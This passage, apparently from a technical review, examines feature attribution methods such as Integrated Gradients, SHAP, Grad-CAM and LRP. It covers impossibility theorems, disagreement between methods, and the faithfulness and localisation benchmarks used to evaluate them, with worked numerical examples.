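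Under the corrected theorem, Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single steady route, satisfies symmetry and is unaffected by changes of units. The Shapley value meets every condition except the single route. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify that condition because a single route takes little computation, so this version of the theorem is no reason to think that Shapley values divide the credit wrongly.

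They also prove that other sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients. Each set includes a condition that the Shapley value fails:

| Distinctive condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Proportionality (see the section on SHAP) | Attributions are proportional to the inputs when only their sum affects the output |
| Symmetric monotonicity | If the output always rises at least as fast in one input as in another, the first gets at least as much credit per unit of change |
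| Shares by exponent | Each term of the Taylor series is divided in proportion to its exponents |

Suppose two people invest 1 and 3 in the same fund, which pays out the cube of the total, (1 + 3)³ = 64. Integrated Gradients divides this into 16 and 48, in proportion to the investments. The Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Proportionality seems fair here because both contribute the same thing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning, where the inputs may be as different as age and income.

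Integrated Gradients is not always defined. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the straight path from the baseline to the input runs along the kink where x1 = x2, so the partial derivatives the method integrates don't exist.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that one method is best for every purpose. In their view, the distinctive conditions describe the situations that suit Integrated Gradients.

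### Two functions with the same attribution

An axiom can describe the attributions without making them useful for a particular question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study what a user can infer about a model from its attributions. A simple case compares two functions of one input at x = 1, with a baseline of 0:

| | f(x) = x | f(x) = 4x − 3x² |
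|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution from any complete method | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at x = 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

With only one input, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), so two functions for which this difference is 1 get the same attribution. But a small increase in x can raise one function and lower the other, and someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which will happen.

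The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. A user sees the attributions at one input x and must decide which of two behaviours the model shows when part i changes slightly, such as rising or falling. Let p be the user's lowest chance of a correct answer for any model with the first behaviour, and q the lowest chance for any model with the second. For every complete and linear method,

p + q ≤ 1.

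No way of reading the attributions guarantees better results than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5, or always answering "rising", which gives 1 + 0.

Linearity has a narrower meaning here. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each part, then each part must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both meet this condition. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

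- The part can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some baseline values lie outside the range of small changes in question.
- The possible models include functions that behave as required near x and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

One can see why the theorem holds by constructing a model that depends only on part i:

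1. Give the model whichever behaviour is wanted near x.
2. By linearity and completeness, the attribution of part i is the output at x minus the output at the baseline.
3. Bend the function between x and the baseline until this difference has any desired value.

A rising model and a falling model can therefore get identical attributions. The same construction also applies to occlusion with a fixed baseline. Occlusion is complete for models that depend on a single part, though not in general.

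Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. One is recourse, finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome, such as a higher income on a loan application. The other is checking for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect the diagnosis. Increasing a part with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and the output may still be sensitive to a part with zero attribution. For example, x − x² gets an attribution of 0 at x = 1, although its slope there is −1.

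People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem shows only that an explanation fails somewhere, whereas this theorem applies close to the input being explained. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, distinguishes sensitive from insensitive models if the changes are small enough.

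### How far the theorem reaches

This worst-case theorem shows that a large class of models contains misleading ones, but training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result for the models a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 0.5 and 1, a complete attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope for 25% to 50% of these models.

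That condition isn't enough to guarantee the stated range. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the average is 0.64, but the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models. The range holds if the baseline values also average zero.

Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether a heat map can find an important region.

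The theorem also covers only questions about small changes around x, not questions about the baseline. In the example with two functions, the attribution of 1 correctly measures how far the output has risen from its value at x = 0. The theorem assumes that the user sees attributions at a single input. With a complete method and a fixed baseline, the user could compare the totals at x = 1 and x = 1.1 to learn whether the output rises or falls, although running the model twice would show the same thing.

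*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result, showing that one number per feature can't represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The paper proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead. For the running function, a score of 3 for region 1 and a score of 2 for the pair reproduce the output for all four combinations of visible and black regions.

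### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then query the model. To find out whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, a user can change the watermark many times and record the model's output.

Such a test can give guarantees if the model's slopes have a known limit, because an output change of a given size then can't be confined to an arbitrarily narrow range. Suppose a feature may vary by up to 0.05, slopes are at most 1, and the output changes by 0.01 somewhere in this range. The output must then differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range, so ten random queries find a difference with a probability of at least 89%. Knowing the limit on the slopes doesn't help complete and linear methods, because the impossibility theorem still holds.

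The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting over 90% of models sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is feasible for one watermark but not for every region of a photograph. Direct queries therefore work best when the user already has a specific suspicion, and a heat map can still help the user form one.

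### Recourse and robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove a different limit in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. Robust here means that the attributions change continuously with the input, so nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. According to Bilodeau and colleagues' summary, continuous methods can fail to provide recourse near inputs where the right direction of change switches.

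Suppose a model approves applications with x below 0 or above 1, and applicants can change x by at most 0.6. An applicant at 0.3 can succeed only by lowering x, so the attribution must be negative to indicate the right direction. At 0.7, only raising x works, so the attribution must be positive. A continuous attribution must then be zero somewhere between these points, where it indicates no change even though every applicant in that range can succeed by moving in at least one direction.

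This result holds without completeness, so dropping that axiom doesn't avoid the conflict. In cases like this one, a sudden jump in the explanation is not a defect, because the correct advice also changes suddenly. An explanation could also list both directions instead of giving a single number.

### Building attributions from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. Completeness and the dummy axiom already fix the attributions of any function that depends on a single input. With linearity and a smooth model, they also give

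attributions = gradient at x × (x − b) + attributions of the remainder,

where the remainder is the part of the function that its tangent at x misses. If a small change in the model's outputs can cause only a proportionally small change in the attributions, then the curvature of the model limits the second term. With a zero baseline, all such methods therefore resemble Gradient × Input when the model is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that they may share its faults, such as a tendency to trace edges in the image.

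This objection is weaker for models that curve strongly. For the running function, Gradient × Input gives (5, 4) and the Shapley value gives (4, 1), so the remainder matters a lot. The condition on small changes also excludes Integrated Gradients. The function 0.01·sin(1000·(x1 − x2)) always stays within 0.01 of zero, but Integrated Gradients gives it attributions of (10, −10) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline.

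Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other axioms. For two inputs between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Start with a function that equals 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. If x1 lies within the rectangle's range for the first input, input 1 gets an attribution equal to the rectangle's width in the other direction. Otherwise it gets zero. The reasoning is that if the rectangle covers almost every value of x2, then x1 mostly decides whether a point falls inside.
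2. Approximate the model with many small rectangles, each multiplied by the model's output there.
3. Add up the attributions of all the rectangles and let their size shrink to zero.

The result for input 1 is

attribution of input 1 = ∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy.

This is the average output when input 1 keeps its value and the other input varies from 0 to 1, which statisticians show in partial dependence plots. For the running function at (1, 1), the attributions are (3.67, 2.5).

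Other starting rules for the rectangles lead to other methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that every linear method that is stable in their sense is a weighted sum or integral of the model's outputs, with weights that may be negative. The Shapley value with a black baseline has this form. For region 1, its weights are ½ for the two images that show the region and −½ for the two that hide it, which gives ½·(5 + 3 − 0 − 0) = 4. For ReLU networks, Taimeskhanov and Garreau also derive an exact formula that adds up one term for each part of the input space where the network is linear.

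The framework replaces the choice of axioms with a choice of weights. Taimeskhanov and Garreau begin to address this by looking for weights that recover the important features of a linear model, but someone must know those features in advance. Like RISE, their two-input example can give a nonzero attribution to an input the model ignores. If the model is f = x1, input 2 gets 0.5. This version also doesn't avoid the problem Bilodeau and colleagues identified, since for a single input it returns f(x), which is 1 for both x and 4x − 3x² at x = 1.

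### Five choices and a checklist

Since no set of axioms settles the matter, Sarpong and Commey concentrate on what studies should report. Their survey, published in July 2026, draws on 105 works and traces the differences between methods to five choices:

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a part to be absent? | SHAP and its variants |
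| Reference | What is the prediction compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | Which route leads from the baseline to the input? | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion, RISE |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes from layer to layer? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

They turn this into a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, so readers see the assumptions along with the heat map. For the running function, a study reporting (3.67, 1.33) should state the black baseline and the straight path, and one reporting (4, 1) should state that hidden regions turn black.

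The survey's reporting advice is sound, but its summary of the theorems is less reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods satisfying both of their theorem's requirements, such as Integrated Gradients, can still fail on certain questions. The survey misreports this as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. It also repeats the original uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients without mentioning that symmetry is too weak to support it.

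Sarpong and Commey also wrongly list DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the standard LRP rules as implementation-invariant. The networks f and g are a counterexample for DeepLIFT, and the sigmoid example is one for ε-LRP outside ReLU networks. Elsewhere in the survey, they note that a complete method based on discrete gradients, as DeepLIFT is, can lack this property. A study that uses DeepLIFT should therefore report the exact structure of the network, because the five choices alone don't determine the attributions.

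## What experiments say about choosing a method

Because the theorems do not narrow the choice to one method, researchers also compare methods by experiment. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large network, so every experiment needs a substitute, such as the drop in the score when highlighted regions are removed or the position of the object in the photograph. Which method performs best often depends on the substitute.

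### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one said the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

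Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The last column of the table shows their values for the running function, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2², at the input (1, 2), where Gradient × Input gives (11, 16) and occlusion gives (11, 8). Both regions count as top features.

| Measure | What it records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both methods list | 1 |
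| Rank agreement | Share of top features in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of top features with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0 |

They then compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP on four datasets. For news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the image parts being ranked. The rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 over superpixels, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over single pixels.

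Feature agreement was higher on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants, but high agreement is easier to reach there because the comparison used the top five of only seven features. Two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average.

On both tabular datasets, the gradient generally agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree. Han and colleagues' local-approximation framework predicts this split, because the gradient and SmoothGrad estimate slopes while the other two estimate contributions. Much of the measured disagreement therefore comes from comparing slopes with contributions.

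Rank correlation can also exaggerate small differences. In the attributions (5, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and (5, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03), only the first word matters, but their rank correlation is 0.2 because the order of the three negligible words is reversed. Their ordinary (Pearson) correlation is almost 1. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) recommends Pearson correlation for comparing methods on text.

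Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Krishna and colleagues conclude in the abstract that practitioners have no principled way to resolve disagreements. They base this on only 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements at work, 12 of whom either used personal rules of thumb or had no solution.

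*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a network. That could spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is right. All the main methods that measure contributions agree on a linear function, so training could increase agreement by making the network more nearly linear.

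### Same prediction, different model

Attributions can also change when the method stays the same and the model changes. In the preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP values from four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets. The models had similar average accuracies, between 79.2% and 82.7%, and the comparison used only cases for which all five predicted the same class. Comparing all ten pairs of models on 9,351 such cases gave 93,510 comparisons.

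The rank correlation between the two sets of attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in one tree model and age in the logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana concludes that choosing a type of model also means choosing an explanation. The results support this for tabular data, but the models were equivalent only in a weak sense, because two models can predict the same class when one gives it a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Their outputs can also differ on the altered inputs that SHAP uses. If two models gave the same output for every input, their exact SHAP values would be identical under the same value function.

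The preprint's control experiment is also less decisive than it looks. Tree models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with no spread, which suggests that changing the seed did not change the model. In a smaller test, 34.4% of pairs had correlations below 0.5 even though both models were neural networks, so the type of model can't be the only cause of low correlation. The preprint's only test on image classifiers is a preliminary one using handwritten digits.

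### Deletion and insertion

The most common test of faithfulness removes parts of the input in order of attribution, highest first, and records the network's output after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these outputs, and a lower area is better because it means the highest-rated parts mattered most. The insertion score starts from an empty image and reveals the highest-rated parts first, so a higher area is better. *Less is More* (2025) uses both scores.

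These scores can disagree even when the test works perfectly. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a ball. One dog is enough to add 2 to the score, a second dog adds nothing more, and the ball adds 1. Two rankings of the three objects give these results:

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Deletion score | Output during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, dog, other dog | 3, 2, 2, 0 | 1.83 | 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.83 |
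| Dog, ball, other dog | 3, 3, 2, 0 | 2.17 | 0, 2, 3, 3 | 2.17 |

The ranking that starts with the ball scores better on deletion, because removing one dog changes nothing while the other is visible. The ranking that starts with a dog scores better on insertion, because a dog is the most useful object to add to an empty image. *EvalAttAI* (2023) found the same kind of reversal in experiments on convolutional networks, where methods that ranked best by deletion could rank worst by insertion.

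The choice of replacement for a removed part matters just as much. Suppose the input to the running function is (1, 1), and that in the training images region 1 has an average brightness of 0.9 while region 2 is always black. Occlusion that replaces a region with black gives attributions of (5, 2), so it ranks region 1 first. If occlusion instead replaces a region with its average value, removing region 1 lowers the output only from 5 to 4.5, while removing region 2 lowers it from 5 to 3. The attributions are then (0.5, 2), so region 2 ranks first.

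| Explanation | Deletion score, black replacement | Deletion score, average replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 1.25 | 4.18 |
| Occlusion with the average | 2.75 | 3.43 |

Each of the two explanations scores better on the test that defines removal the same way it does, although both describe the same function without error. Covert and colleagues found the same effect in a trained network in their digit experiments. A deletion score therefore means little unless the study states what replaced the removed features and explains why that replacement suits the question.

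*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes a score that deletes one part of an image at a time and keeps the altered images within the range the network can handle, to limit the distortion from images unlike the training data. Among 23 methods, Integrated Gradients could outperform both perturbation methods and relatives of Grad-CAM on this score. The signs of the attributions also mattered more than researchers had assumed. Deleting one part at a time still leaves joint effects largely untested. Occlusion has the same limit under Sensitivity-n.

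It is useful to check any test on maps that explain nothing about the network. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) tried three: the edges in the image, a bright spot with a Gaussian shape, and random values. None of the faithfulness tests ranked all three badly on every network and dataset. An edge map can score well on a deletion test because edges often coincide with the object, so a good score alone doesn't show that a map depends on the network.

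### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("Remove and Retrain") to avoid the problem of unfamiliar images. They remove the highest-rated parts of every image in the dataset, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed parts contained information that the new network couldn't get from the parts that remained.

The new network was trained on altered images, so their strange appearance should no longer cause the fall in accuracy. But ROAR, like the retraining in Covert and colleagues' digit tests, measures how informative the parts of an image are rather than how the original network used them. Suppose again that two regions always match and the original network uses only region 1. A perfect heat map highlights region 1, but once that region is removed, the new network learns to use region 2. Its accuracy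 doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the correct map a poor score.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If ROAR follows a heat map and removes bird-shaped areas from images of birds and car-shaped areas from images of cars, a new network can learn to recognize the class from those shapes. Krishna and colleagues add the practical objection that people often explain models they cannot access or retrain. ROAR is better suited to finding informative parts of a dataset than to checking an explanation of one finished network.

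### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of test. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer starting from the output layer, and recomputes the heat map. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

This test catches maps that deletion can miss. In the experiment with uninformative maps, the edge map and the Gaussian spot, which don't use the network, scored badly. But a large change in the map doesn't prove that the original was right, because a method that draws new random values each time would also pass.

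A correct map can also change very little when the last layer's weights are randomised. Suppose that layer adds up two features, a dog's head with an activation of 10 and the background with an activation of 0.1. Trained weights of 1 and 2 give contributions of 10 and 0.2, while random weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give −5 and 0.15. The head still dominates because randomising the last layer doesn't change the activations below it. If the map ignores signs, the two pictures look almost the same, and the randomisation test would penalise the method even though both maps are correct.

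*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) critiques this top-down version. The examples above suggest that the test can expose a method that ignores the model, provided researchers first work out how much a correct map should change, but that it can't rank the methods that pass by how much their maps change.

### Locating the object, and comparing methods at the same layer

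Localisation tests compare the map with the position of an object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside a box around the object. The score is easy to compute, but a faithful map can miss if the network relies on the background.

One alternative is to join several photographs of different classes into a grid and measure the share of positive attribution that falls in the photograph of the class being explained. In a grid of four, a map with positive attributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1 scores 0.6 for the first photograph, while a uniform map scores 0.25. This method doesn't need bounding boxes, but photographs of similar-looking animals can still contribute to each other's class scores.

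In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) therefore pass each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own final classifier. The score for one photograph then can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them must be an error.

When the same class appears twice in the grid, Grad-CAM wrongly highlights a photograph that doesn't affect the output. It uses a single weight per feature map, so a feature that matters in the top-left photograph also lights up in the disconnected bottom-right one. Gradient methods do almost perfectly because the gradients in the disconnected photograph are zero, but this doesn't show that they divide credit correctly within the photograph that does affect the output.

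Rao and colleagues also point out that most comparisons give Grad-CAM an easier task. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input explain the whole network down to the pixels. To compare the methods fairly, they applied each one at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. Their main tests used VGG19 and ResNet-152 on photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence. Each test used 2,000 attributions per method.

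On the ordinary grids, most of the difference between these three methods came from the layer at which they were applied. At the input, positive attributions from Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, both methods localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did poorly at early layers. The trend also held for five other convolutional networks.

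At every layer, RISE did poorly and LRP did well, though LRP's results depended strongly on the propagation rule. With the γ rule, small changes in the extra weight on positive contributions could greatly affect the score.

Coarse maps have a further advantage in these tests. Rao and colleagues took pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps for VGG19, on grids of 448 by 448 pixels, and blurred them with a filter 257 pixels wide. The blurred maps localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, although they still explained the whole network. Blurring did not help Gradient × Input on networks with batch normalisation, a step that re-centres the signals between layers, so the benefit can depend on the network.

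### Images with known causes

Synthetic datasets give researchers more control over the evidence. FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, contains computer-generated birds made of separate parts. Researchers can remove a bird's beak without leaving a black patch in its place, then measure how the network's output changes.

A dataset's definition of a class doesn't show how a network recognises it. If a species always has a red beak and a long tail, a network can rely on either one. The change in output after removing a part is therefore better evidence of what the network uses than the class definition. It is still an occlusion measurement, so it can miss a part when another part gives the network the same information.

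A more general objection is that methods may behave differently on natural photographs, where parts have no clear borders and backgrounds carry information. The disconnected grids partly address this because they use real photographs, and it is known which parts can influence the score. They can show when a method credits parts that cannot influence the score, but finding how much credit each of the other parts deserves requires a more detailed experiment.

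### Whether rankings carry over

Most large comparisons have used convolutional networks. In the August preprint *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 photographs. For the pointing game, the average rank correlation between two networks' rankings of the methods was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was only 0.17 between the convolutional network and EfficientViT-B2, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation.

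The table shows some of the localisation results. In the pointing game, a random point scores about 0.61 because the boxes are large and central. The last three columns use a stricter measure, the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure. VarGrad is similar to SmoothGrad but uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

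| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline | Gradient, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| PVT-v2 (reduced attention) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| MaxViT-S (blocks and a sparse grid) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
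| MobileViT (part convolutional) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Grad-CAM's perfect scores in the pointing game drop to between 0.51 and 0.60 on the stricter measure. VarGrad beats it on three networks and ties on two. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM does worse in the pointing game than a randomly chosen point. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that the low score arises because linear attention spreads the network's final features too evenly over the image. In a check on 20 images, those features varied about half as much across the image as Swin's.

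Stability also depends on the network. One test measured how much the map changed after a small change to the image, so lower scores are better. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16, where a few extreme images dominated the average. A good score doesn't guarantee a useful map, since a map that never changed would score perfectly without explaining anything. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but it was barely better than a random point at locating the object.

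The benchmark's main test of faithfulness, which worked much like the Sensitivity-n experiments and used random sets of 224 pixels, showed no statistically reliable difference between methods. All the average correlations were between −0.07 and 0.09.

This may reflect the settings more than the methods. Each set covered less than half a percent of the image, and 20 sets per image give a standard deviation of about 0.23 by chance, close to what Nishankar and colleagues observed. They also took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring. For 3·x1 − 2·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the attributions (3, −2) exactly predict the effect of removing any set of inputs, but their absolute values (3, 2) do not.

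A method's settings can also change how well it performs. AttnLRP led Achtibat and colleagues' removal test on ViT, but Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad all beat it in Nishankar and colleagues' new pointing game. The two studies tested different properties, and they seem to have used different versions of AttnLRP. Nishankar and colleagues describe the ε rule in the linear layers, whereas most of AttnLRP's lead in the earlier study came from the γ rule.

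The preprint is also limited by its use of one random seed and of networks that differ in size as well as design. Its timings should be treated with caution, because SmoothGrad came out faster than a single gradient even though it averages many gradients. The largest gap is still informative, since occlusion took about 11 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.03.

Rankings may carry over better between datasets when the network type and test stay the same. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tested vision transformers by setting 196 patches to zero one at a time and subtracting the area for most-important-first removal from the area for least-important-first removal:

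| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| LRP | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AGCAM | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 |

The order is the same on both datasets, although these scores come from the paper that introduced BiCAM. The choice of test also matters, since AGCAM narrowly beats BiCAM on ImageNet when only most-important-first removal is counted.

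For a convolutional network or a standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM is a reasonable way to find roughly where the evidence is, and it takes little compute. The current results don't support using it on networks with linear attention, and they don't show that any one method is the most faithful for all architectures. Someone with a new type of network needs to test the candidate methods on that network, using a kind of removal that matches the question they want to answer.

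### Whether heat maps help people

*Less is More* argues for evaluating attributions with objective measures of faithfulness instead of human judgment. This makes sense for finding out what the network used, since a person can prefer a map just because it outlines the object. But a faithful map can still fail to help its user, and only a study with people can reveal that.

The evidence from such studies is mixed. GALORE's regions helped people learn to distinguish two birds, but that experiment tested teaching, not whether people understood the network. According to Krishna and colleagues' review of earlier work, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists understood interpretability tools poorly and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. Krishna and colleagues also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting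 and correcting a model's mistakes. That last study examined models rather than heat maps, but it shows why a user's confidence is a poor measure of success.

A more direct experiment would show a network's predictions to two groups of people, one with heat maps and one without, and ask them to predict its answers for new or altered images. A third group should see maps from an unrelated network. If that group did as well as the group with the real maps, any benefit would come from drawing attention to parts of the image, not from information about the network.
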